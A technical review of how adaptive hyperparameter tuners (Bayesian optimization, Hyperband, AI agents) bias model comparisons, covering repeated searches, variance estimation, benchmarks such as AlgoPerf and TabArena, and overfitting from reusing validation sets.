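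For an arm fixed in advance, Shin and colleagues give an exact formula:

bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / (expected number of tries)

If an arm gets more tries when its average is high, the covariance is positive and the bias negative. The formula follows from the fact that an arm's expected total payout equals its true mean times its expected number of tries. A researcher with many independent search runs can therefore approach the true mean by adding up all the scores from one region and dividing by the total number of trials there. Averaging the runs' separate averages would keep the bias. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), by the same group, derives conditions under which an arm's average still converges to its true mean as data accumulate.

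### Successive halving and Hyperband

Bayesian optimization adapts the choice of configurations, while another group of methods adapts how long each configuration trains. In successive halving, a researcher trains many random configurations briefly, discards the worst half, and trains the rest for longer, repeating this until one remains. She must decide in advance whether to try many configurations briefly or a few for longer, and the better choice depends on how early in training the good ones stand out.

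Hyperband avoids this decision by running several versions, called brackets. The table shows the plan that *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) used for a small image classifier. The plan keeps the best third of the configurations at each stage and allows each configuration at most 81 passes over the data.

| Passes over the data | Bracket 1 | Bracket 2 | Bracket 3 | Bracket 4 | Bracket 5 |
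|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 configurations | | | | |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | | | |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | | |
| 27 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | |
| 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Hyperband samples 128 configurations here and trains ten of them fully. All 128 are independent draws, and so are the 81 scores after one pass in the first bracket. The last bracket is an ordinary random search, so its five scores are independent draws from F. The other five fully trained scores are not draws from F, because each belongs to a configuration that was selected for scoring better than others earlier in training. The score of the first bracket's survivor would follow F^81 if performance after one pass predicted the final ranking perfectly, since the survivor would then be the best of 81, and it would follow F if early performance had no predictive value. Its actual distribution usually lies somewhere between the two, and one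 run isn't enough to determine where.

Li and colleagues tuned a convolutional network on three image datasets, giving each tuner enough compute for 50 full training runs and repeating each search ten times. Hyperband was over twenty times faster than random search. The only other tuner that consistently beat random search given twice the compute was a version of SMAC, a Bayesian optimizer, that also stopped unpromising trials early, and it outperformed Hyperband on one dataset. BOHB, one of several Hyperband descendants that Kadra and colleagues list, replaces Hyperband's random draws with TPE, so it adapts both the configurations and their training time.

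Lourie and colleagues suggest fixed stopping thresholds, which would make these scores i.i.d. again. For example, a trial might continue past the first pass only if its accuracy is at least 60%, and past the ninth only if it is at least 75%. Each trial's score when it stops then depends only on its own configuration and seed, and in the same way for every trial, so the estimators and bands from the earlier sections apply.

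The resulting curve describes the model family under that stopping rule, so it may differ from the curve for full training. Setting a fixed threshold also requires a guess or a separate pilot experiment, whereas Hyperband compares configurations with each other, so its users don't have to know in advance what a good early score is. A threshold that suits a fast-learning model family could also eliminate most configurations of a family that starts slowly but finishes higher.

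### People and AI agents as tuners

Manual tuning has the same structure as Bayesian optimization, except that the function A is a researcher's judgment. The history it uses starts before the first trial, because an experienced researcher remembers earlier projects and published results. She also can't repeat the search independently, since she can't forget what she learned the first time.

AI agents that design experiments can also choose configurations based on earlier results. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), two agents, running on the language models Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments in 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In each cycle, an agent received the twenty best results so far, a summary of recent experiments and the logs of recent crashes, and then proposed three to five configurations. A separate program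 expanded the promising ones into variants and removed near-duplicates. The paper describes the agent as a policy that maps the history to the next configuration, which is how Kadra and colleagues define a tuner.

The paper groups the experiments by architecture, meaning the pretrained network that extracts features from the video and the component that combines them over time. Its main result is that differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variance in scores among 838 experiments run after the last of several bug fixes. Differences within architectures, which the paper attributes to hyperparameters, accounted for the other 6%. The paper concludes that the agents were searching for architectures and not just adjusting hyperparameters.

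A variance share depends on which experiments are run. Suppose two architectures have average scores of 0.9 and 0.5, each receives half the experiments, and hyperparameters spread the scores around each average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Architecture then accounts for 80% of the variance. If the agents halve the spread by trying only sensible hyperparameters, the share rises to 94%. If the spread stays at 0.1 but they give 95% of the experiments to the better architecture, the share falls to 43%. The model families and the search space are the same in all three cases.

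The study's own figures vary in the same way. When Li took ten experiments from each of eleven architectures, the share fell from 94% to 50%. Equal sampling corrects for the unequal group sizes, but the agents still chose the hyperparameters within each group. Among the 2,039 experiments that used the best feature extractor, V-JEPA 2, the choice of the other component accounted for only 3.5%. The overall share is therefore high largely because the agents also tried weak feature extractors.

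If configurations were drawn at random, architecture's share of the variance would describe the search space itself. Li ran such an experiment on a second collision dataset, with only 31 trials, and found that architecture accounted for 75% of the variance. Judging by the reported test statistics, the analysis fitted 16 separate architecture effects to these 31 scores, in which case architecture's share would average about 53% even if the scores were pure noise.

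To simulate random search, Li shuffled an adaptive record of the 3,003 experiments that followed the last bug fix. The metric is average precision, which is high when a model ranks the collision videos above the others.

| Search | Best average precision after 50 experiments |
|---|---|
| Agents' experiments, shuffled | 0.9876 |
| Agents' experiments, in their real order | 0.9852 |
| Configurations drawn at random from the whole space | 0.9648 |

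The shuffled record did better than the agents because shuffling moves some configurations that the agents found late to the start of the search. Because this baseline still depends on the configurations the agents chose, Li also ran the random search in the last row, with 172 new configurations.

The agents' lead of about 0.02 over this random search is still hard to interpret. Their 50 experiments were the first after the last bug fix, but the agents had already completed more than 7,400 others. Bugs had distorted many of those earlier scores, but the agents had already turned to V-JEPA 2 as their feature extractor, while the random search still drew from all six options.

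## Repeating the whole search to compare adaptively tuned models

The trials of an adaptive search depend on one another only within a single run. Suppose a researcher finishes a run of T trials, deletes the tuner's record, and starts again with new random seeds but the same search space and budget. After k such runs, she has k final scores. Like the trials of a random search, these scores are i.i.d. because each is the same function of its own random draws. She can average them, compute the standard error of the average, and compare the average with that of another model family.

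The runs are no longer independent if the tuner starts each one from the best configurations of the last, or if the researcher narrows the search space after seeing the first few. A program or an AI agent can start each run with no record of earlier ones, which a person tuning by hand can't do. The results also apply only to the tuner the researcher repeated. Repeated runs would correctly put family Q ahead of family P under the adaptive rule from the previous section, but the two could still tie under a different rule.

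The drawback is the amount of compute required. A random search of T trials yields T independent scores and, from them, a tuning curve. Repeating an adaptive search k times takes k × T trials and yields only k independent observations, although each run records the best score after every trial, so a researcher can average the runs at every budget up to T. With 20 runs of 200 trials, each model family needs 4,000 training runs, against 200 for one random search.

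### Twenty searches on each of five tasks

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) used five tasks to measure how much the result of a search changes when the search is run again.

| Task | Model | Hyperparameters tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | VGG11, a convolutional network | 4 |
| Labelling every pixel of a photograph | A network built on ResNet18 | 3 |
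| Judging the sentiment of film-review sentences | BERT, a pretrained language model | 3 |
| Judging whether one text implies another | BERT | 3 |
| Predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system protein | A small plain neural network | 2 |

They first studied the randomness in training. For each source, they trained the model 200 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Resampling the data produced the most variance in the score. Changing the initial parameters generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training examples.

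They then repeated the tuning on each task, running random search, Bayesian optimization and grid search 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per run. An ordinary grid would give the same result every time, so they shifted its limits slightly at random. With everything else fixed, repeating the search changed the final score about as much, on average, as changing the initial parameters did. In most cases the spread between runs stopped changing before 50 trials, so a longer search would not have removed it. They expect this to hold only for search spaces like theirs, which were small.

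Omi and colleagues gave each reinforcement learning algorithm 200 trials per dataset and found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of cases, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. This need not contradict the findings of Bouthillier's group, who compared only the winners of repeated searches, because Omi's figure covers every configuration in a search. Omi's group also found that scores near the top of a search lie much closer together. In tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, the ranking of the algorithms stayed sensitive to the budget even after the best scores had begun to level off. Omi's group suggests 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise.

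### Tuning once and retraining many times

Bouthillier's group call the full procedure the ideal estimator. For each of k repetitions, the researcher draws a new data split and new seeds, tunes from scratch with T trials, and tests the best configuration. Most researchers don't have the computing time for this, so they tune once, retrain the best configuration k times with new seeds, and average the results. This takes about k + T training runs instead of k × T, or 200 instead of 10,000 when k and T are both 100. In the group's experiments, 100 repetitions took 1,070 hours with the ideal estimator and 21 hours when they tuned only once.

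The cheap average is less accurate because all k scores share the luck of a single search. Write the i-th score as μ + b + eᵢ, where μ is the average over all possible searches, b is the luck of this search, and eᵢ is the luck of the i-th retraining. Let V be the variance of one score, and let ρ be the share of V that comes from b. This share is also the correlation between any two of the scores. Averaging shrinks the eᵢ but leaves b untouched, so:

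variance of the average = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρ × V

For k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.10V + 0.45V = 0.55V. Ten independent searches would give 0.10V. The table shows this variance as a fraction of V.

| Scores averaged | Independent searches (ρ = 0) | One search, ρ = 0.1 | One search, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.505 |

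With ρ = 0.5, retraining can never do better than two independent searches, however often the researcher does it.

The correlation depends on what she changes between retrainings. If she keeps the same data split, the luck of that split also becomes part of b. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the initial parameters, as most published work did at the time, 100 retrainings were equivalent to at most about two full searches. Changing the data split as well raised this to between two and ten, depending on the task, and changing everything except the hyperparameters raised it to between two and 100. Each added source of randomness makes the individual scores more variable, but it also makes their errors less correlated, which matters more for the average.

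Retraining one search's winner 100 times is a poor use of compute when it reduces the variance only as much as running two searches. If a search takes 100 trials, one search plus 100 retrainings takes 200 training runs, the same as two complete searches. A compromise is to run a few searches and retrain each winner. Three searches of 100 trials with 33 retrainings per winner take about 400 runs and, at ρ = 0.5, reduce the variance to 0.17V.

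### How often one method beats another

Having estimated the two averages, a researcher still has to decide whether the difference matters. Bouthillier's group propose asking how often method A would beat method B if both were run again. She trains A and B in pairs, giving both the same data split and, where it makes sense, the same seeds, and counts the share of pairs that A wins. This share estimates P(A > B). She then resamples the pairs with the bootstrap to get a confidence interval. (The bootstrap fails for a best score, but it works for a share, which is an average.)

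She concludes that A is better only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5, so that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above a threshold γ, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. The group recommend γ = 0.75. If A and B have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and the two scores in each pair are independent, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between their mean scores.

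The second test is lenient. If A wins 21 of 29 pairs (0.72), the interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.87, and A passes even though its estimated share of wins is below the threshold.

The number of pairs needed follows from a standard formula, where z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%:

N ≥ ((z + z) / (√6 × (γ − 0.5)))²

For γ = 0.75 it gives 29 pairs. Detecting smaller advantages takes many more, 181 for γ = 0.6 and 722 for γ = 0.55. If every pair required a fresh search of 100 trials for each method, 29 pairs would take 5,800 training runs. Tuning each method once and retraining it 29 times would take 258 runs for both methods together.

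To measure error rates, the group simulated comparisons using the variances from their five tasks. The table gives approximate rates.

| Rule for declaring A better | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| A wins a single comparison by the required margin | 10% | 75% |
| A's average over 50 runs is higher by the required margin | Under 5% | 90% |
| The test of P(A > B), with 50 pairs | 5% | 30% |

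The rule in the first two rows required a margin of about two standard deviations, which the group chose to match the average published improvement. A method with a lead that large wins about 92% of comparisons, so the rule misses most methods that win 75% to 90% of the time. The group acknowledge that the margin is at fault. A t-test would miss fewer of these methods because it sets its margin from the variance and the number of runs.

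The group report that their test still controls errors well when each method is tuned only once, though less well than with the ideal estimator, and they offer no guarantee. The result depends on ρ, the share of the variance in a method's scores that comes from the luck of its search. Suppose A and B are equally good on average, each is tuned once, and ρ is 0.5. With normally distributed scores, A's configuration will then beat B's in more than 75% of retrainings in one comparison out of four. Retraining more times only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. If ρ is 0.1, A's configuration wins this often in about 2% of comparisons.

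### Why a comparison might use an adaptive tuner anyway

The main argument for adaptive tuners is that they find better configurations. The strongest evidence comes from a contest for tuning programs at the NeurIPS 2020 machine-learning conference, which Turner, Eriksson and colleagues describe in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Each program had to tune small standard models on 60 hidden problems, with 128 trials for each problem, run in 16 rounds of eight. A score of zero matched the average result of one random trial, and 100 matched the best known result. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and the top 20 all used a surrogate model.

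| Tuner | Average score after 128 trials | Random trials needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team (Huawei) | 93.5 | 15,512 |
| TuRBO, default settings | 88.9 | 2,756 |
| Hyperopt (which uses TPE), default settings | 82.4 | 477 |
| OpenTuner, default settings | 76.9 | 156 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 |

Tuners ranged from about 1.2 to 121 times as efficient as random search. The largest multiples reflect how slowly random search improves near the best known result. It was 24 points short of that result after 128 trials and 6.5 points short after 15,512, so halving the distance took about twelve times as many trials. A few bad runs account for part of the gap, since random search scores 88.7 using the median over runs instead of the mean. The contest measured only validation performance.

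Turner and colleagues obtained these figures differently for the two kinds of search. For random search, they pooled 256 runs into 32,768 trials per problem and computed an unbiased estimate of the whole curve. For the teams' programs, they had to repeat the entire search on each problem, 30 times for every team and 100 times for the top 20, which took 768,000 trials for each of those 20 teams. When they bootstrapped the repeated scores, the top five teams kept the same order in 90% of resamples.

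Repeated adaptive runs can still be more efficient than random search for comparing models that are close to their best. Twenty-two runs of TuRBO take about as many trials as random search needs to match one of them, so for the same number of trials a researcher gets 22 observations at that level from TuRBO and one from random search. At small budgets random search is more efficient, because one search gives the whole early part of the curve.

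Random search is weakest when many hyperparameters matter. By the earlier formula for smooth surfaces, halving the remaining gap with twenty effective hyperparameters takes about a thousand times as many trials. Lourie and colleagues accept that such models need another way to measure tuning difficulty, but the models they measured had one or two effective hyperparameters.

People also argue that a comparison should use the tuner that practitioners will use. This is sound in principle but doesn't clearly favour Bayesian optimization. Turner's group cite a survey of NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 papers, in which 80% and 88% respectively tuned their hyperparameters, but only 7% and 6% used anything other than manual tuning, grid search or random search.

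Some recent work on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) does use adaptive tuners, but it usually runs the search once and repeats only the final training. *LoMETab* (2026) tunes each model with up to 100 Optuna trials and then trains the winner with 15 seeds. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) uses TPE with 20 random trials followed by up to 180 adaptive ones, and also trains the winner with 15 seeds. If the search accounted for half the variance, averaging 15 seeds from one search would be less precise than averaging two independent searches with one seed each. The second study's average over its 45 datasets is more reliable than its result on any one of them, because it ran a separate search on each dataset and the luck of those searches partly cancels out.

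Sergazinov and colleagues also let an AI agent tune a model directly on four datasets, changing one thing at a time for 50 rounds. The agent did 0.1% worse than ordinary tuning and cost $20 to $50 per dataset. Repeating the agent's search 20 times to measure how much its results vary would cost $400 to $1,000 per dataset and model family.

### Random search with more trials, or more machines

Other experiments, including the Hyperband study, found a much smaller advantage for Bayesian optimization. In that study, most of the tuners compared with Hyperband could not consistently beat random search given twice the compute. In the 2020 contest, doubling random search's trials would have been enough to match OpenTuner but not Hyperopt. The two results come from different models, budgets and generations of tuners. The budget matters because, as a tuner gets closer to the best possible score, random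 search tends to need a larger multiple of the tuner's trials to match it.

Dodge and colleagues measured time as well as accuracy when they compared determinantal sampling with Spearmint, as described earlier. They tuned six hyperparameters of a text classifier and repeated each search 25 times. They ran Spearmint's 20 trials one at a time, in batches of two, and in batches of ten.

| Method | Rounds × trials per round | Average best accuracy | Time to find the best model |
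|---|---|---|---|
| Determinantal sampling | 1 × 20 | 82.61% | Shortest |
| Spearmint | 2 × 10 | 82.65% | Nearly twice as long |
| Spearmint | 10 × 2 | 82.70% | – |
| Spearmint | 20 × 1 | 82.76% | Over ten times as long |

Accuracy rises slightly with each additional opportunity to learn from earlier scores, but the total gain is only 0.15 percentage points. Every method trains the same number of models, so the time saving matters only to someone with enough machines to run 20 trials at once. The saving is also more relevant to delivering one model quickly than to comparing model families, because a researcher with many machines can run repeated searches in parallel.

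On a different search space, the adaptive tuner TPE did worse than random search. Averaged over 50 searches of 20 trials each, it found the worst models of any method the group tried. They suspected that it had settled on one area before exploring the rest.

### Random search for the comparison, an adaptive tuner for the final model

Lourie and colleagues consider random search the right tool during research, when the question is how hard a model family is to tune. They suggest that another algorithm can then find the best configuration for deployment.

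Suppose a researcher is choosing between two model families. She runs 50 random trials of each and compares their tuning curves with confidence bands. She then gives the winner another 100 trials with a Bayesian optimizer. The optimizer would have begun with random trials anyway, so she can start it from the 50 she already has. The project takes 200 training runs, whereas 20 independent adaptive searches of 100 trials for each family would take 4,000.

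The comparison must exclude the adaptive trials, because reporting the winner's score after all 150 trials beside the loser's best of 50 exaggerates the difference. The design also assumes that the family that wins under random search would win under the adaptive tuner too, and P and Q show that it might not. If the two curves are close, she can run the adaptive tuner on both families a few times before choosing.

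### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf is a benchmark for training algorithms, the methods that adjust a model's parameters during training. It measures how long each algorithm takes, on fixed hardware, to reach a target score on a set of tasks. It has two sets of rules for tuning.

Under the external-tuning rules, the developers of an algorithm submit one search space for all tasks. The organizers sample configurations from it and count only the fastest trial. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the first competition, explains that the organizers repeat this search five times and take the median of the five best times. This is a small version of the ideal estimator, with the whole search as the repeated unit, and the median keeps one lucky search from deciding the result.

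Under the self-tuning rules, an algorithm gets no outside tuning but can adapt its own settings during training, for instance by trying several configurations in sequence. The time this takes counts towards its score, so *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, concludes that tuning should save more time than it takes. Adaptively tuned algorithms can then be compared without special statistics, because each complete run, tuning included, is one observation. The original rules took the median of five such runs and allowed three times the external-tuning budget.

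The current version, AlgoPerf v1, keeps both sets of rules but allows self-tuning algorithms only 1.5 times the base budget. They must also use one configuration for all nine tasks, and the time developers spend finding it beforehand does not count toward the budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the self-tuning results for 13 submissions. A version of Schedule-Free AdamW came first and reached the target on six tasks.

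To see how much tuning matters, the group also ran 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on all nine tasks. They scored each configuration by its average speed across the tasks, where speed is the time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target. They extrapolated for runs that fell short of the target.

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters | Configurations with an average speed of 0.2 or less | Speed of the best single configuration | Speed with the best configuration for each task |
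|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | **0.99** | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | **1.97** |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW is fastest if the researcher has to use one configuration for every task, and Muon is fastest if the researcher can tune for each task. DiLoCo has the highest expected speed with five trials or fewer, because almost none of its configurations fail.

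Kasimbeg and colleagues computed these expected speeds by drawing random subsets of the 100 configurations without replacement, which approximates the unbiased estimator described earlier. The configurations came from a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly, as a Sobol sequence does. A random subset of them is more like a random search than like a smaller Halton sweep, so the curves are best read as estimates for random search.

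### TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for tabular data, evaluates 16 models on 51 datasets, using one default configuration and 200 random ones for every model that could be tuned. It scores each configuration by eight-fold cross-validation on the training data and picks the one with the best average. It repeats this procedure on 9 to 30 train-test splits of each dataset, with more splits for small datasets. The project trained about 25 million models in total. *Beyond IID* (2026) extends the system to 142 datasets and uses up to 60 splits for the smallest.

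Each repetition selects again from the same 200 configurations, so the repetitions all share the luck of the original draw, as in the estimator that takes less compute. With 200 configurations this probably matters little for most models. Because the configurations are independent, Erickson and colleagues could validly estimate the effect at smaller budgets by drawing random subsets of them.

This also makes the data reusable. AutoGluon's *TabArena* page offers the stored results for download so that others can simulate hyperparameter searches without training anything. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same idea to its own bank of 16,000 configurations. It compares configurations selected on other datasets with 2,000 random selections, which would take too much computation if each one required new training.

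Stored trials also let researchers repeat adaptive searches many times with little compute. A program hides the scores, lets a tuner choose one configuration at a time, and looks up each result. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compares tuners this way using TabArena's results. But the tuner can choose only from the stored configurations, of which most models have 201. It can't refine a good learning rate by trying values that weren't stored, and for those models every tuner has found the same best configuration after 201 trials.

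## Reusing one validation set across many trials

A search of 200 trials usually scores all 200 models on the same validation set. The best score is partly due to luck, even in a random search, where the scores are independent given that set. How much is due to luck depends on how similar the models' mistakes are, and adaptive tuning can increase it.

### Three parts of a validation score

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, write a model's accuracy on a finite dataset as its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unlimited data from the same source, plus an accidental error from the sample. That error has two parts, so the score of trial i is:

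score of trial i = tᵢ + c + eᵢ

Here tᵢ is the true accuracy of model i. The shared error c is the same for every trial and is positive when the validation set happens to be easy. The specific error eᵢ is positive when the set happens to suit model i. Of the two errors, only the specific one can change which configuration scores highest, because the shared error raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

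For a model with 80% accuracy and a validation set of 1,000 examples, the two errors together have a standard deviation of sqrt(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points.

### The best of thirty equally good configurations

Suppose thirty random configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their errors are independent. The highest of thirty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 82.6% on the validation set, but only 80% on average on new data.

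Sampling configurations independently does not remove the luck from their validation scores. Even an unbiased estimate of the tuning curve includes this luck, because the curve shows the expected best validation score. For these configurations, it would climb from 80% to 82.6% over thirty trials even though tuning gains nothing.

In practice the errors are correlated. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation r, only a fraction 1 − r of the variance is specific to each configuration, and the overstatement is multiplied by sqrt(1 − r). The table gives the overstatement in percentage points for 1,000 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80%.

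| Trials | Independent errors | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The overstatement is also smaller when configurations differ in true accuracy, because chance then has less effect on which one scores highest. If true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the overstatement for thirty trials at r = 0.6 falls from 1.6 points to about 0.4.

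### Models tend to make the same mistakes

Models' errors are correlated because some examples are easy for nearly every model and others are hard for nearly all of them. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if they had the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. For two equally accurate models, the rate of disagreement is proportional to 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their errors, so disagreement of 15% instead of 38% implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, the value in the middle column of the table.

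The group found the same tendency within searches. It trained 320 random configurations of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and their predictions agreed far more often than chance would explain. In an automated search over architectures, twenty randomly chosen models with an average accuracy of 96.8% agreed on 97.5% of the images, which again implies a correlation of about 0.6. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports strongly correlated errors between two neural networks on CIFAR-10.

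Luck has little effect on scores from large evaluation sets. Mania and colleagues calculated that 50,000 images are enough to measure about 257,000 models to within one point each, with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those images to choose the models. Accounting for the models' similarity raised that number about fourfold.

### What an adaptive tuner adds

Suppose a search space has two regions, and every configuration in both has a true accuracy of 80%. Similar configurations tend to make similar mistakes, so chance can raise or lower the scores of a whole region. On one validation set, the first region scores 81% and the second 79%. Random search divides its trials evenly between them, so its average score is the correct 80%. An adaptive tuner moves to the first region and stays there, so its average score is a point too high. With another validation set, it might have moved to the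 second region.

In theory, reusing a validation set can inflate scores much more. If 300 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no validation questions by flipping coins, the best will get about 54.5% right. A majority vote of the 150 or so that scored above 50% will get about 62% right on those questions and 50% on new ones. Mania and colleagues note that selective combinations of this kind can make the error in the validation score grow in proportion to sqrt(k/n) for k models and n examples, compared with sqrt(ln k / n) for models chosen in advance. Going from 30 to 300 models multiplies sqrt(k/n) by 3.2 and sqrt(ln k / n) by 1.3. A hyperparameter tuner has much less freedom than this, since it can only pick settings and can't build a model by combining others that scored well by chance.

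Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) measured the effect in real searches in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*. They ran random search and the Bayesian optimizer SMAC3 on 48 classification and 16 regression datasets, repeating every search 100 times. Each search had 250 trials and covered both the choice of method, from 17 classifiers or 15 regression methods, and its hyperparameters. On the larger datasets, the models trained on 1,000 examples and the validation set had 500.

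The group examined every configuration a tuner proposed, not only the winner, to separate adaptive overfitting from the luck involved in picking the highest score. For each position in the search, it averaged the gap between validation and test performance over the 100 repetitions. An easy validation set raises the scores of early and late trials alike, so it can't create a trend. Under random search, the expected gap is about zero at every position. If the gap grows during a tuner's search, the tuner must be moving towards configurations that suit this validation set.

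| Type of dataset | Datasets | Adaptive overfitting found | Average overstatement of the winner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 29 | 25 | 3.3 points |
| More than two classes | 19 | 16 | 2.9 points |
| Regression | 16 | 3 | – |

The group found adaptive overfitting by Bayesian optimization on 41 of the 48 classification datasets, using a strict correction for the number of tests, but the effect was modest. On a census dataset called adult, validation scores overstated the performance of the last configurations proposed by about 0.8 points on average, and that of the winner by 2.2. Most of the winner's excess therefore came from picking the highest score, which random search does too.

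A larger validation set reduced the overstatement of the winning model's performance more under random search than under Bayesian optimization. With 100 validation examples, the overstatement was 1.1 times as large under Bayesian optimization as under random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times as large. Bayesian optimization still found models with better test performance, but comparing the two methods on validation scores alone would exaggerate its advantage.

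Two studies from 2026 found less overfitting. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, validation and test results improved together over 200 trials, with only small gaps late in the search. On the tasks that tuned a single model family, validation and test results stopped improving at the same time, which the paper attributes to the limited search space. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents running on Claude Opus develop models for eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from one validation set. Performance on that set stayed close to performance on data the agents never saw. Their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, ten times as many as Schröder's, which probably explains part of the difference.

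### When tuning makes the model worse

An overstated score does not harm the model if the search still picks the right configuration. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines overtuning as the loss that results when a search's current choice does worse on new data than a configuration it had previously ranked first. Suppose the first configuration has a test error of 20%, a later top-ranked one has 15%, and the final choice has 16% despite a better validation score. The overtuning is one percentage point, or 20% of the five points that tuning had gained.

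The group reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. It left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance, because the relative measure is unstable for such runs. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain. In about 10%, the loss was at least as large as the gain, so the final model was no better than the first one tried. Nearly all of these runs used random search or a fixed grid, so overtuning does not require an adaptive tuner.

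In a closer analysis of one collection, the odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500, and about five times as high for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as for a penalized linear model. A flexible model family may therefore gain more from luck on the validation set than a simple one, which would skew comparisons between them.

Compared with random search, the Bayesian optimizers HEBO and SMAC3 raised the odds of any overtuning by 9% and 21% respectively, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise in the scores.

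### Tuning every model on the test set

Many researchers tune models on the same data they use to report results. They often use the validation sets of ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, this way because the organizers withhold the official test labels. Fregonara and colleagues measured how this affects comparisons between models. They tested eight models on each of five benchmarks. For each model, they did 30 runs of 30 random trials, with a new split of the data for each run, and trained 36,000 models in total. From the 30 trials in each run, they picked the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score, then compared the two on the test set.

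| Benchmark | Examples available | Gain from tuning on the test set, in points | Change in the ranking of the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 | None |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 | None |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 | One neighbouring pair |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 | One neighbouring pair |
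| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 | None |

The inflation occurred in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and it was smallest on the benchmark with the most data. For 35 of the 40, it was smaller than the standard deviation of the model's score from one run to the next. It can still matter when scores are averaged, because averaging 30 runs reduces the random variation in the mean by a factor of more than five but leaves the inflation unchanged.

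The rankings better support the group's conclusion. Tuning on the test set raised all the models by similar amounts, so the best model stayed the same on every benchmark, and the two pairs that swapped places were nearly tied. This stability depends on tuning all the models the same way. When the group tuned one model at a time on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival.

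The study sampled configurations at random, so it does not measure the effect of tuning adaptively on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian optimization or manual tuning could produce larger gaps. Their result therefore concerns how much chance inflates the best score among random trials, and evidence on adaptive overfitting has to come from experiments like Schröder's.

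### A separate test set and limited feedback

A separate test set removes the optimistic bias from the winner's score, but it can't improve the choice of winner, and the new score still has sampling error. Picking the best of several model families by test score biases the winner's score upward again. With eight equally good families, 1,000 test examples and a correlation of 0.6 between their test scores, the winner's test score is on average about 1.1 points too high.

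A researcher could also hold back a third set only for choosing among the configurations the search found. The evidence that this helps is weak. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which a selection set made the final models worse because it left less data for tuning. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI research agents on past Kaggle competitions, using one hidden set to guide the search and another for the final choice. Choosing by the second set made only a marginal difference.

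Using a fixed evaluation that the agents did not control mattered much more. With this protocol, the agents' average position on the human leaderboards rose from the 72nd percentile after 24 hours to the 76th after 72 hours. When the agents graded themselves on splits they chose, they stayed near the 57th. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that the "overfitting" in earlier agent research came mainly from noisy and inconsistent evaluation.

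Another option is to give the tuner less feedback. Bertran and colleagues replaced the validation score with a single bit indicating whether the agent's new model beat the best so far. The agents did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets.

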